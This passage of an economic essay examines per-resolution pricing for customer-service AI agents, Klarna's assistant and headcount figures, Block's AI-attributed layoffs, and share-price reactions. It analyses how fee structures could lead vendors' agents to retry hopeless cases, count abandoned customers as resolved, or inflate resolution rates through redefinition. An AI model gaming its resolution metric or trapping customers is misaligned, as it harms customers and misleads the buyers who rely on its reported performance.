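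Sierra argues that older vendors lose license revenue when they improve their agents, because customers then need fewer human staff. Fin's founders had the same worry, and Sacra's *From Seats to Per-Resolution Pricing* quotes them as saying "we may need to cannibalize a little bit of our seat business". A vendor can probably recover that revenue by also charging for resolutions. If Zendesk loses a $115 seat, it needs only 77 resolutions a month at $1.50 to make up for it. If the person in that seat had answered 500 cases a month, Zendesk could collect up to $750 for resolving them with the agent, more than six times the price of the seat. An older vendor therefore has nearly as strong a reason as Sierra to want the agent to take over the work.

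The trouble comes with cases that the agent may not be able to solve. Suppose it has already tried once and can either hand the case over for free or try again. Trying again costs the vendor k. Let g be the chance that the second attempt solves the problem, and f the chance that the customer silently gives up and the vendor counts the case anyway. The vendor gains by trying again when

(g + f)p > k

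If k is 5 cents, the vendor gains whenever g + f is above about 5 percent. The split between g and f makes no difference to the vendor.

The buyer has more to consider. Let h be what it costs the buyer to have a person handle the case, and L what it loses when a customer gives up, in repeat calls and lost business. A genuine resolution saves the buyer h − p. A false one also saves h − p, but costs L. Ignoring the customer's irritation at the delay, the buyer gains from the second attempt when

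g(h − p) > f(L + p − h)

If h is $6 and L is $30, the buyer loses unless genuine resolutions outnumber false ones by about five to one. The vendor gains even when the buyer loses, as long as the combined chance of a genuine or false resolution is above 5 percent.

If a difficult case has a 10 percent chance of being solved on another attempt and a 15 percent chance that the customer gives up, the vendor expects to make about 20 cents by having the agent try again, and the buyer expects to lose $3.25. If the agent tries again on 4,000 such cases a month, it solves 400, another 600 customers give up, and the other 3,000 still reach a person. The resolution rate rises from 50 to 60 percent, as in the first example. The vendor earns another $990 in fees and spends $200 on the extra attempts, while the buyer is $12,990 worse off.

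The buyer paid $990 to have its staff handle 1,000 fewer cases, which saved $6,000. It may not notice the $18,000 it lost, because that loss is spread over customers who didn't complain and might have left anyway.

In some businesses, the buyer profits from false resolutions along with the vendor. If L is less than $5.01, the buyer comes out ahead on every customer who gives up, because a human agent's time costs more than the fee. A water company with no competitors could be in this position, and only its customers would then be worse off.

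The incentive can also make an agent hand cases to a person too early. If a complicated case would take $1.50 of computing to solve, a vendor with a flat $0.99 fee loses money even if the agent is certain to succeed. The buyer would rather pay the vendor $2 than have a person do it for $6, but the contract fixes the fee. Sierra partly avoids this by negotiating higher fees for problems that would take a technician 20 minutes on the phone.

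### Contract terms that would change the result

The table shows what the vendor would gain or lose each month from the 4,000 extra attempts under different contract terms, using the same assumptions as before.

| Contract term | Vendor's monthly gain or loss |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | +$790 |
| Refund when a customer comes back, as a third of the 600 do | +$592 |
| A second model rejects half of the false resolutions | +$493 |
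| Refund for every false resolution | +$196 |
| No fees at all unless 90% of resolved cases left the customer satisfied | −$5,150 |
| Audit of a tenth of cases, with a refund and a $20 penalty for each false resolution | −$469 |
| The same $0.99 fee for a handoff | −$200 |

Even perfect refunds reduce but don't remove a vendor's incentive to attempt a case rather than hand it over. A vendor that refunds the fee for a false resolution loses only a few cents of computing compared with handing the case over, so it has little reason not to try. The published terms of Fin, Zendesk and Salesforce include such refunds or free categories, but no penalties.

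The satisfaction threshold has by far the largest effect, because the vendor would lose the fees for its good work too. The example assumes that 95 percent of the original 5,000 resolutions were genuine, and the extra attempts lower that share to 86 percent. If the threshold were 80 percent instead of 90, the vendor would keep the whole $790, so a threshold only works if the buyer sets it near the agent's actual performance. The buyer also has to measure satisfaction, and people who give up on a chat don't usually stay to answer a survey about it.

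An audit can work with a fairly small sample. In the example, the buyer checks a tenth of the cases and finds 60 of the 600 false resolutions. Any penalty above about $12 on top of the refund then makes the extra attempts unprofitable. The buyer has to contact customers to audit properly. Salesforce offers transcripts if a buyer disputes a bill, but Raje presents them as a way to check that the rules were "applied correctly", and a transcript in which the customer goes silent would pass that check.

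Zendesk's second model is a cheaper kind of audit that covers every case. Zendesk supplies both the agent and the model that checks it, and earns more when the check uses a looser standard for what counts as resolved, though Zendesk (2026) calls the confirmation independent.

A vendor that earns $0.99 whether its agent resolves a case or hands it to a person has no financial reason to keep a hopeless case, but it could save on computing by transferring every customer at once, even those with easy cases. Fin sensibly charges for a handoff only where the buyer has told the agent to finish with one. For example, an insurer could have the agent collect photographs and a policy number and then pass every injury claim to a person. Fin would earn as much from that as from settling the claim. Before the change in 2025, it would have had a reason to advise the insurer against this procedure.

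### The case for paying by result

Outcome fees protect the buyer from an agent that doesn't work. If each case costs the vendor 20 cents to handle and each resolved case brings in 99 cents, the vendor loses money when it resolves fewer than about 20 percent of cases. A company that buys seats pays the full price however badly the software performs, even if nobody uses it. Futurum Group says the resolution fee transfers performance risk to the vendor, and TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* notes that Zendesk could now incur costs it can't pass on.

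Sierra argues that charging per resolved case aligns its interests with the buyer's, since it gets paid only for completed tasks. This is true for cases that are genuinely resolved. In the worked example, their interests differ only over customers who give up, and there are two reasons to think vendors won't exploit this difference much.

The risk of losing buyers can discourage a vendor from making the extra attempts. Suppose a vendor earns $2,950 a month per contract and loses 2 percent of its contracts each month, so that the average contract lasts 50 months and brings in $147,500. With the extra attempts, it earns $3,740 a month per contract. If cancellations then rise above about 2.5 percent a month, the average contract brings in less than before, and a few angry buyers would be enough to cause that. But this risk deters the vendor only if buyers find out about the extra attempts and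 the vendor cares about income four years away. A vendor that hopes to raise money or be sold within a year may care more about the resolution rate it can show now.

The buyer also controls much of the handoff. Fin's buyers write their own rules for when the agent should transfer a customer, and by default it does so when someone asks for a person or shows frustration. Sher suggests adding rules that transfer frustrated customers sooner, so that fewer of them leave and get counted as resolutions. Each such rule reduces Fin's fees, so publishing this advice suggests that the company isn't trying to trap people in conversations.

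### Whether the fee changed the agents

Vendors now advertise their agents by resolution rate. Fin says it resolves 76 percent of queries on average without a person. When Salesforce (2026) announced the purchase, it praised Apex, the AI model Fin built for customer support, for resolving more cases than the leading general models. So at least one vendor has a specialized model promoted on the same measure that determines its fees. This is closer to the last of the five links than anything in the venture funds' essays. But a company that charged per seat would also want a model that solved more problems. And a published rate that counts a customer's silence as a resolution doesn't show how many customers got what they needed.

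Sierra comes closest to saying that the price affects the product. It keeps tuning agents after launch and says its commitment to this is "embedded in our outcome-based pricing model". It doesn't say whether the tuning has changed when its agents hand cases to humans. In July 2026 Sierra launched Horizon, whose agents call and text people over weeks or months about matters such as loan refinancing and insurance sales, according to Sacra. These agents are far more autonomous than one that answers a question, and outcome fees suit them because a completed refinancing is easy to define. Sierra may have built Horizon for that reason or because models had become good enough.

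Salesforce's help site is some evidence that the fee matters less than one might expect. Salesforce says its agent there has handled 4.3 million inquiries and resolved 70 percent of them, which is close to Fin's rate. The agent did this mostly or entirely before Salesforce introduced the resolution fee. Salesforce was answering its own customers, so it had staff costs to save, as any buyer does, but no fees to collect.

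Since May 2026, Zendesk's resolution rate has included contained cases as well as verified ones, as its *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains. Suppose that of 1,000 conversations, 450 are verified, 150 are contained, and 400 go to a person or involve no real automation. The rate is 45 percent under the old method and 60 percent under the new one, although the agent and customers are the same. Zendesk warned buyers that the rate might rise, recalculated up to two years of their past results, and doesn't charge for the added cases. But anyone who compared a rate from April with one from June could have mistaken the new definition for a better agent. At the conference where Zendesk promoted its new pricing, it said the era of "deflection", meaning keeping customers away from staff without solving their problems, was over, but it can't rule out deflection in contained cases.

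### Investors, buyers and customers

The timing suggests that investors' essays did not start outcome-based pricing. Fin was charging per resolution in 2023, a year before Rampell published his argument for selling the clerk's work instead of the filing cabinet. Investors may well have learned the pricing model from companies like Fin. Vendors now use the same language as the funds. Zendesk's president of product, Shashi Upadhyay, told TechRadar to think of agents as "a unit of labor".

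Buyers account for more of the change. Constellation Research thinks vendors are offering outcome fees to ease worries about unpredictable computing charges, and Futurum Group thinks they are responding to doubts about whether AI is worth the money. Both are concerns a buyer would raise. A Salesforce survey found that the use of AI agents in customer service rose from 39 percent in 2025 to 66 percent in 2026, according to CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent*.

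In a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers by the research firm Gartner, 64 percent said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. The answers are now three years old, and many people were probably thinking of bots that could do little except recommend an article. Customers who can get a refund in a minute at midnight may feel differently. Some buyers have also reconsidered, including the payments company Klarna, which resumed hiring people for customer service after promoting an AI assistant as a replacement for them.

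Lawmakers have begun to treat access to a person as a right. A European Union directive that applies from June 2026 lets consumers ask for a person when they buy financial services online from a firm that uses a chatbot or a similar tool. In the United States, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill senators introduced in July 2025, would require call centers to say when they use AI and to transfer callers who ask for a person.

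A right of this kind helps customers who ask for a person. Some of the fees in the worked example come from customers who don't ask, so the effect depends on how easy asking is. Suppose every message from the agent had to include a button for reaching a person, and half of the 600 customers who gave up pressed it. The vendor would lose $297 in fees, and the buyer would spend $1,800 more on staff but avoid $9,000 of losses. An ordinary business should want that button even if it weren't required. The water company wouldn't, because its customers can't go elsewhere and each one who reached a person would cost it $6 instead of the 99-cent fee.

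## Klarna: replacing support staff before a stock listing

Klarna, the Swedish payments company that went back to hiring support staff, has published figures about its AI assistant and its employees since early 2024. It lets shoppers pay later or in installments, earns most of its revenue from fees that shops pay, and bears the loss when a shopper doesn't repay. Klarna buys AI, and it made its boldest claims in the year and a half before it sold shares to the public, so investors could have influenced the company indirectly.

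Press accounts often confuse the AI assistant's work with the fall in Klarna's own headcount. For example, Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* says that Klarna laid off about 700 employees in 2022 to make way for AI, but according to Fortune (2024), Klarna didn't partner with OpenAI until 2023. The 700 support agents in Klarna's later announcement were a different group who didn't work for the company.

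### What the assistant did

Klarna announced its AI assistant in February 2024, after a month of use. According to the release in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished their chats in under 2 minutes instead of 11, made 25 percent fewer repeat inquiries, and were as satisfied as with human agents. Klarna expected the assistant to improve profit by $40 million.

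The later figures in the table come from The Information's report on Klarna's filing for its stock listing, Crowdfund Insider's *BNPL Fintech Klarna Opens Direct Line to CEO, Powered by AI* (2025), Kantrowitz's interview with chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski in *Klarna CEO* (2025), and CXM (2025).

| Date or period | Conversations a month | Share of chats | Equivalent agents | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
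| February 2024 | 2.3 million | Two-thirds | 700 | $40 million expected |
| All of 2024 | – | – | Over 800 | $39 million |
| May and June 2025 | 1.3 million | Two-thirds | 800 | – |
| November 2025 | – | – | 853 | About $60 million |

These figures come from Klarna itself and are hard to reconcile. In its first month, the assistant held about 3,300 conversations for each agent it supposedly replaced, but by mid-2025 it held about 1,600 a month. Klarna may have started counting several conversations as one "errand", and the assistant had taken on harder work, such as telling customers why Klarna had turned them down for a service, which it couldn't do at launch. The number of equivalent agents depends on more than a count of conversations, so outsiders can't check it. It is also unclear whether the $60 million is a yearly saving or the total since launch.

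The comparison with human agents probably makes the assistant look better than it is. It does best on simple questions, such as whether a payment went through, while people get more of the difficult ones. If customers rate both equally, the assistant may be doing worse than a person would on the same questions. Easier questions must also explain some of the difference in speed.

### Headcount and revenue per employee

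Klarna outsources its customer service, and its *Annual Report 2025* describes the outsourced agents as "not part of Klarna's workforce". Replacing them therefore couldn't reduce its employee count, which fell for other reasons.

Klarna had 5,527 employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 at the end of 2023 and 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to Banking Dive. It had 2,795 by the end of 2025. The largest drop, 1,175 people, came in 2023, before Klarna announced the assistant.

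Klarna achieved most of this reduction by not replacing people who left. Heise online's *Because of AI* reports that by December 2024 the company had not hired for a year. Fortune (2026) reports that Siemiatkowski told a podcast that about 20 percent of employees leave each year. At that rate, a company that started with 5,527 employees and hired nobody would have 2,830 after three years, very close to Klarna's actual number. A hiring freeze is enough to explain the fall in headcount. AI may have helped Klarna keep growing with half the staff, but the headcount alone doesn't show this.

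Klarna must have hired more than a hundred people in 2025 despite its hiring freeze, because 740 employees left but headcount fell by only 627. Revelio Labs, an outside firm, estimates in *How many employees does Klarna Bank have?* that the workforce grew by about 1 percent in the year to June 2026. Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, without layoffs. With a fifth of the staff leaving each year, Klarna could replace about half of those who leave and still reach that target.

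Klarna presents the result as revenue per employee, which reached $1.24 million in 2025, or 3.6 times the 2022 figure. Klarna (2026) said this proved that "you can do more with less". Halving the number of employees would have doubled revenue per employee even if revenue had stayed flat. The rest of the increase came from revenue, which rose to about 1.8 times its 2022 level.

Outsourcing further distorts revenue per employee. If Klarna had moved another 500 jobs to contractors, the figure would have risen to about $1.5 million with the same people doing the same work. Replacing a contractor with AI leaves it unchanged, so the assistant, Klarna's best-documented use of AI, does not directly raise the figure that Klarna offers as proof.

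Klarna's wage bill also shrank by a smaller proportion than its workforce. According to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*, average pay rose by nearly 60 percent as the workforce fell from 5,527 to about 2,907. Together these changes would cut the wage bill by only about a sixth. Siemiatkowski had promised employees a share of the gains from AI, which helped persuade them to accept the shift, according to Fortune (2024). But average pay probably also rose partly because engineers now make up more of the staff.

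### The reversal of 2025

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality", according to Outsource Accelerator. Klarna began recruiting customer-service agents under a flexible arrangement like Uber's. Many news outlets concluded that the AI had failed.

Klarna may not have retreated from automation. Kantrowitz reports that the recruits would handle difficult conversations that Klarna had previously outsourced. If so, they replaced other people, and the assistant kept handling the same work. Siemiatkowski's admission of a quality problem is credible because it was awkward for him to make before a listing, but the problem may have come partly or entirely from the cheap human support Klarna had also been buying. If unhappy customers had forced Klarna to retreat, the case would be good evidence that users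 can correct a buyer that automates too much, even one about to sell shares.

The later figures support this. The assistant handled two-thirds of chats at launch and still did when Klarna announced the hiring. Six months later, Klarna estimated that the assistant did the work of 853 agents, up from 800. Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz that the assistant was starting to take over "level-two support", the harder cases that first-line agents pass on. This move into harder cases is the clearest documented change in the system's design, and it made the assistant more autonomous.

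Siemiatkowski also said the number of jobs AI did would keep rising, but so far it has risen slowly. The assistant handled two-thirds of chats in both February 2024 and May 2025, and people handled the rest. Klarna was adding better human support while it continued to automate, but it was automating more slowly than its chief executive implied.

There is less evidence that Klarna turned human support into a paid extra. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* notes that Siemiatkowski spoke of using people for "VIP service" and AI for easy questions, and that Klarna sells tiered memberships. Klarna had 3.5 million subscriptions at the end of 2025, but many were trials, and the total doesn't show that members were paying to talk to a person. Klarna could instead have wanted human agents who knew its products for the cases where mistakes cost it most.

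Klarna's accounts are consistent with a company that kept automating while spending somewhat more on people. Its *Form 6-K* (2026) shows that customer service and operations cost $51 million in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from $46 million a year earlier. Active customers grew faster, so the quarterly cost per customer fell from 50 cents to 43.

### What investors were told and what they paid

Siemiatkowski promoted labor replacement before the listing. In August 2024 he described an internal goal of about 2,000 employees, according to Fortune (2024). Later that year Klarna used an AI-generated version of him to present its results. He said this was meant to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs. In November Klarna announced that it had filed confidentially for a US listing, as Daly (2024) reports.

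Klarna was more sober in its public filing in March 2025. It attributed the lower headcount to its own decision to shrink as well as to AI, and expected further reductions. The Information called the savings "pitifully small". The assistant's $39 million in savings equaled 1.4 percent of Klarna's $2.8 billion revenue in 2024.

Still, $39 million was more than Klarna's net income of $21 million for the year. The sale of its Checkout business contributed much more to that year's result, with a gain of 1.8 billion kronor (roughly $175 million), but an investor who overlooked the sale could have concluded that the assistant had made the company profitable.

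Klarna listed on September 10, 2025 at $40 a share. According to its prospectus (Klarna, 2025), existing shareholders were selling 29.3 million shares and the company 5 million. Klarna received $169 million after costs, out of an offering of about $1.37 billion. Most of the money therefore went to earlier investors rather than to more automation. Those investors had a reason to want a convincing story about AI, because they were selling.

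The assistant's direct savings can account for very little of Klarna's share price. At $40 a share, the company was worth roughly $15 billion. If investors had paid 20 times the assistant's $39 million of annual savings, that would have added $780 million, about 5 percent of the total. They might have paid more because they expected AI to reduce other costs, but *The Current #12*, the venture firm NEA's analysis of the prospectus, instead emphasized Klarna's network of shops and shoppers and its control over its own lending. Investors evidently didn't value Klarna like an AI developer, since the company was worth about five times its 2024 revenue, compared with about 50 times a year's revenue for Anthropic.

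### After the listing

Klarna had record sales but returned to losses in its first results as a listed company, Payment Expert (2025) reported. Klarna's annual report attributes the 2025 loss to credit losses and share-based pay. Credit losses rose by 2.5 billion kronor, roughly $250 million. Klarna has claimed that the assistant saved at most $60 million, about a quarter of that increase, even if the $60 million is a yearly figure. The increase in share-based pay alone was about as large as the claimed savings.

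Loans affect Klarna's profits much more than support staff do. In the fourth quarter of 2025, its margin after credit losses, funding and other transaction costs was $372 million, below its forecast of at least $390 million. Klarna said its longer loans had grown faster than expected, and it has to set money aside for possible losses when it makes a loan, before it earns the interest. Klarna also paid $132 million of interest on its funding that quarter, so if higher rates raised this bill by 10 percent, it would pay an extra $53 million a year, nearly all of the $60 million.

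The share price also faced pressure unrelated to the business. According to Klarna, a restriction on selling pre-listing shares ended on March 9, 2026, so many more shares could reach the market.

The clearest fall came on August 18, 2026, when the shares lost as much as 22 percent, from about $19.51. *BNPL Fintech Klarna Group's Shares Plunged Sharply on Updated Guidance* (Faridi, 2026) attributes the fall mainly to lower forecasts for revenue and transactions. Adjusted operating income had more than tripled to $91 million in the second quarter, according to Klarna (2026), but investors evidently gave more weight to slower growth. By October 5 the shares were at $13.09, according to Google Finance, down 67 percent from the listing price.

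Credit losses do not explain this later decline well. In the third quarter of 2026, Klarna set aside 0.56 percent of transaction volume for them, down from 0.72 percent a year earlier. Its revenue grew 12 percent, compared with 38 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and it lost $65 million, according to its November release, Klarna (2026). wallstreetONLINE's *Klarna wächst rasant* (2026) reports that profit was below expectations and the outlook was disappointing. Klarna's new shareholders lost two-thirds of their money even though the company had halved its workforce and kept the assistant working, as its chief executive had promised.

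Klarna also had reasons to automate that didn't depend on the listing. It faced steep losses at the start of 2023, after higher interest rates and a slump in technology shares had sharply reduced its valuation. Klarna says its forecast of $40 million in savings was almost exactly right, and it kept the assistant after the listing, which suggests it was acting on realized savings. Investors probably influenced the publicity more than the decision to automate. Klarna announced the assistant's success after only a month, when it was reportedly already considering a listing. In August 2026, almost a year after the listing, Siemiatkowski told shareholders that "we measure our progress in transaction margin dollars", a figure that excludes salaries and customer service.

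## Share prices after AI layoffs and AI product launches

Klarna's workforce shrank over three years, mostly because it didn't replace people who left, so no single day of trading shows what investors thought of the cuts. Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced a similar cut all at once. On February 26, 2026, it told shareholders that it would go from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000, citing AI, and its shares jumped. Three weeks earlier, investors had sold software stocks heavily after Anthropic released AI tools for office work.

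The two events suggest that investors reward companies for replacing employees with AI and penalize companies whose income depends on those employees. If so, investors can push an ordinary employer toward autonomous AI even if they own no shares in an AI developer. But the share prices also reflect other news that came out alongside both events.

### What Block announced on February 26

Block's shares closed at $54.53 that Thursday, before the news, and reached nearly $69 in evening trading (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*). On Friday they lost more than a third of that gain and closed at $63.70, up 16.8 percent from Thursday's close (Ballesteros, 2026, *Block Inc. (XYZ) Skyrockets 16.8% as Firm Lets Go of 4K Employees*).

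Block released its quarterly results and 2026 forecasts at the same time. The table compares them with analysts' estimates. The company figures come mainly from Block's prepared remarks, and the estimates from Kollmann (2026), in *Block Plans To Replace Nearly Half Its Workforce with AI*, and Miller (2026), in *Block Announces Major Workforce Reduction Under Strategic Restructuring*.

| News | Block's figure | Analysts' estimate | Effect of the layoffs |
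|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings per share, last quarter of 2025 | $0.65 | $0.65 | None |
| Revenue, last quarter of 2025 | $6.25 billion | $6.28 billion | None |
| Gross profit forecast, first quarter of 2026 | $2.8 billion | $2.72 billion | Very little |
| Adjusted operating income forecast, first quarter of 2026 | $600 million | $574 million | "Modest", according to Block |
| Adjusted operating income forecast, all of 2026 | $3.2 billion | – | Large |

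Block's results for the past quarter were about what analysts expected, so they can't explain the jump in its share price. The remaining explanations are the forecasts and the layoffs, which overlap. But the first-quarter gross profit forecast, 3 percent above the analysts' estimate, was good news separate from the layoffs. Gross profit doesn't count engineers' pay, so cutting engineers hardly changes it.

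The full-year forecast depends much more on the layoffs. Block expected adjusted operating income to rise by about $1.1 billion in 2026. It projects that the layoffs will save $800 to $900 million a year, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. If the savings ran at half that rate in the second quarter and at the full rate afterwards, they would account for about $530 million of the increase, or a little under half.

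Investors may have been cautious about those savings. Block's forecasts imply that it has about 615 million shares, so Friday's rise added about $5.6 billion to its value. Savings of $850 million a year come to about $640 million after tax. At 15 times profit, roughly what investors were paying for Block before the announcement, those savings would add $9.6 billion to its value. Investors may have already expected some of the cuts, doubted that the savings would last, or feared that a company with 40 percent fewer people would grow more slowly.

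A dollar saved by ordinary cost-cutting is worth as much to shareholders as a dollar saved by software. Attributing layoffs to AI matters because it gives investors a reason to believe that the company will keep growing without the workers it laid off.

Block's shares made their next big jump in November. On November 3, the company reported strong third-quarter results, raised its gross profit forecast for the year by 1 percent and gave its first forecast for 2027. The shares rose 15.3 percent the next day to $87.63, according to SmartArena's *Block* (2026), which warns against tying the move to a single event. Block also told some employees that day that it was eliminating their jobs, but it did so in an internal message and disclosed no total. Results and forecasts can therefore move the shares almost as much as they rose in February, so it would be a mistake to credit the whole February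 gain to the layoffs.

### How an event study works

Economists measure reactions like these with an event study. They first estimate what a share would have returned on an ordinary day. The standard tool is the market model, which splits a share's return into a part that follows the market and a part specific to the company, as *Fin-Bias* (2026) describes it. The researcher fits two numbers, a and b, to several months of earlier trading and then calculates:

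expected return = a + b × market return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Suppose a is zero, Block's shares usually move 1.5 percent when the market moves 1 percent, and the market fell 0.4 percent on the Friday after the announcement. The expected return is then −0.6 percent, and the abnormal return is 17.4 percent. If the prediction is usually off by about 3 percentage points, an error of 17.4 percentage points is very unlikely to be chance.

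For an event that plays out over several days, researchers add up the abnormal returns in a window around it. The choice of window can change the result considerably. Block's shares rose 5 percent on Thursday, before the announcement, and Friday was their fourth straight day of gains. The raw gain over both days was 22.7 percent, compared with 16.8 percent for Friday alone. Including Thursday makes sense if news of the layoffs had leaked, but otherwise overstates their effect.

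Block announced its layoffs and forecasts together, so no time window can separate their effects on its share price. Researchers usually deal with unrelated news by averaging over many companies, since good and bad surprises should roughly cancel. That works less well for layoffs, because companies often announce them with their results, and a company cutting staff may also be changing its forecasts for the same reason.

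### Whether AI made the layoffs possible

Before the layoffs, Block had measured that its engineers were each shipping over 40 percent more code than in September, which the finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, linked to AI coding agents. A 40 percent gain per person lets a team do the same work with 29 percent fewer people. But Block cut more than 40 percent of its entire workforce, including people who don't write code, so the remaining employees would each have to do about 67 percent more to keep output the same. Dorsey, the chief executive, told investors that the tools were improving every week, so he was cutting partly in anticipation of future gains.

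Block had reasons besides AI to cut staff. It employed 13,000 people in late 2023, then eliminated about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 more in March 2025. In early February 2026, weeks before Dorsey's letter, it was warning hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs in a round that could reach 10 percent of staff, as Mascarenhas and Mason report in *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (2026). DL News' *Jack Dorsey’s Block slashes 40% of staff in major AI-driven restructuring* notes that Block had not blamed AI for its earlier layoffs. It also quotes Dorsey conceding that he over-hired during the pandemic by building separate organizations for Square and Cash App, a mistake he says he had corrected by mid-2024.

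Ahuja told Fortune (2026) that she did not think the new cuts were "about bloat." Fortune calculates that Block's gross profit per employee would double to about $2 million in 2026. As at Klarna, most of the increase comes from having fewer employees.

Companies that credit AI for layoffs are often suspected of AI-washing, or presenting ordinary cost-cutting as AI progress, as in Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026). Executives have a motive to credit AI, because doing so implies that the smaller company can keep growing, whereas blaming overhiring admits a mistake and promises only lower costs. Companies may also be cutting jobs to pay for AI, as the investor Brad Conger argued. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts layoff announcements, says that companies outside technology are mostly shifting budgets toward AI. In the first quarter of 2026,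 American employers cited AI for 27,645 planned job cuts, or 13 percent of the total. These figures are based on the reasons employers give, so they include any AI-washing.

Block's results since February are consistent with Dorsey's claim but don't prove it. Gross profit grew 22 percent in the third quarter, even though product development spending fell 11 percent. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) takes this as a sign that AI is filling in for the laid-off workers. According to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026), Block had rehired about four of them by mid-March, and one said the company had called their layoff a clerical error. The rehires were about one in a thousand of those laid off, too few to suggest that Block had badly misjudged whom it needed.

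Lending, however, seems to explain more of the rise in profit than the layoffs do. Adjusted operating income rose by $443 million over a year earlier. Gross profit rose by about $584 million, but losses on loans and payments also rose, by $238 million, to $601.7 million (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*). These two changes account for $346 million of the increase. Lower spending on everything else added about $100 million, less than a quarter of the total. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) likewise attributes the increase almost entirely to Cash App's loans. Costs might well have risen without the layoffs, so the layoffs could have saved much more than $100 million. Still, an investor who saw profit nearly double could easily attribute too much of the increase to AI.

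The business's performance over several years will be a harder test of Dorsey's claim. Engineers maintain systems as well as build features, and a payments company can neglect maintenance for some time before customers notice.

### The sell-off in software shares

In early February, Anthropic released a set of plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work that it had introduced in January. The 11 plug-ins covered jobs such as sales, finance, law, marketing and customer support, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*. On Tuesday, February 3, an index of software and services companies in the S&P 500 fell nearly 4 percent. It slipped again on Wednesday, its sixth straight day of losses. *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* puts the loss since January 28 at about $830 billion.

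In *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, Nolan (2026) names the plug-ins as the trigger, and the timing of Tuesday's fall supports her. But the plug-ins can't account for the whole $830 billion, because the index had already fallen on each of the four trading days before Tuesday and software shares had been weak for months.

The index kept falling, and by February 23 it was 25 percent below its level on January 12, when Anthropic introduced Cowork. It recovered a little after Anthropic announced partnerships with some of the software companies whose shares had fallen.

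The plug-ins had hardly had time to take customers from other companies, so investors were reacting to a forecast. Anthropic was still offering Cowork to paying users as a research preview. Mike Archibald, a portfolio manager, said the legal plug-in competes with an important business of Thomson Reuters, but added that the market sometimes "shoots first and asks questions later". According to S&P Global, Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, thought investors were pricing in a "doomsday scenario". He argued that many customers wouldn't risk their data by moving it to new AI systems so soon.

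The fall looks less extreme once one works out what it implies. A simple way to value a company is to assume that its profit will grow at a steady rate forever:

value = yearly profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)

If investors want 10 percent a year and expect profit to grow by 5 percent, the company is worth 20 times its profit. If they lower their growth forecast to 3.3 percent, it is worth 15 times its profit, a drop of 25 percent, even though profit never falls. A small doubt about the distant future is enough to cause a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars across an industry, so the loss is weak evidence of how many jobs investors expected agents to replace.

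### Fewer employees, fewer seats

Investors had two reasons to worry. Customers might cancel their software and have Claude do the same thing, which is how some investors saw the plug-ins, according to Zahn (2026) in *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*. Or they might keep the software but employ fewer people to use it, a risk that Female Invest's *Software’s AI Reality Check* mentions. Ives's point about data addresses only the first worry.

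Block's layoffs show how job cuts could reduce a software vendor's revenue. Suppose a vendor charges Block $600 a year for each employee who uses its software. With 10,000 employees it earns $6 million, and with 6,000 it earns $3.6 million. The vendor has lost 40 percent of its revenue from Block even though the software is as good as before and everyone who stayed still uses it. It could raise the price to $1,000 per employee to make up the difference, but Block would probably object.

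Selling an agent is a better option for the vendor, as in the Zendesk example. Block saves about $212,000 a year for each job it cuts, based on the midpoint of its projected range, while the vendor loses a $600 fee. If the vendor can sell Block an agent that does some of the missing employee's work, it needs to collect only 0.3 percent of the saving to recover that fee. Any vendor that expects its customers to cut staff therefore has a reason to switch from products that help employees to products that replace them, even without pressure from investors.

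Investors strengthen that reason by marking down the vendor's shares before any customer has shrunk. Managers who own shares lose money immediately, and it costs the company more to buy other firms or pay engineers with stock. But Salesforce and Zendesk were already charging for AI agents well before February 2026, so the sell-off can at most have sped up their shift to selling agents.

Two studies of how share prices respond to AI news only partly support this account. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines 29 releases of leading AI models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Before each release, it ranks American companies by "AI beta", a measure of exposure to AI based on the previous 13 weeks of share prices. Companies with high betas did better around the releases than companies with low ones, which shows that investors treat new models as better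 news for some companies than for others. However, a measure based on share prices may rank a chip maker alongside an employer that hopes to save on wages, so the result can't show that investors were rewarding labor replacement.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), which comes closer to the February events, follows 31 companies around three pieces of news about AI agents between January and March 2026. Shares in vendors of older services did about 2.6 percentage points worse than shares in other companies, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A finer score of each company's exposure to agents had no detectable effect. On February 24, one of the three dates, trading in the vendors' shares was about double its normal volume, but trading in the comparison companies nearly doubled too, so investors were evidently nervous about much more than these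 vendors.

Share prices could also help predict which employers will cut hiring, but a company's growth prospects affect both its shares and its hiring. To address this, *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) fixes each company's exposure to agents as of September 26, 2025, three days before Anthropic released a new version of Claude Code, and then compares how job postings change at more and less exposed companies. A study of AI layoffs would benefit from the same precaution, because choosing companies that announced layoffs and then measuring their returns mixes the effect of AI with whatever else led to the cuts.

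### Other companies that blamed AI

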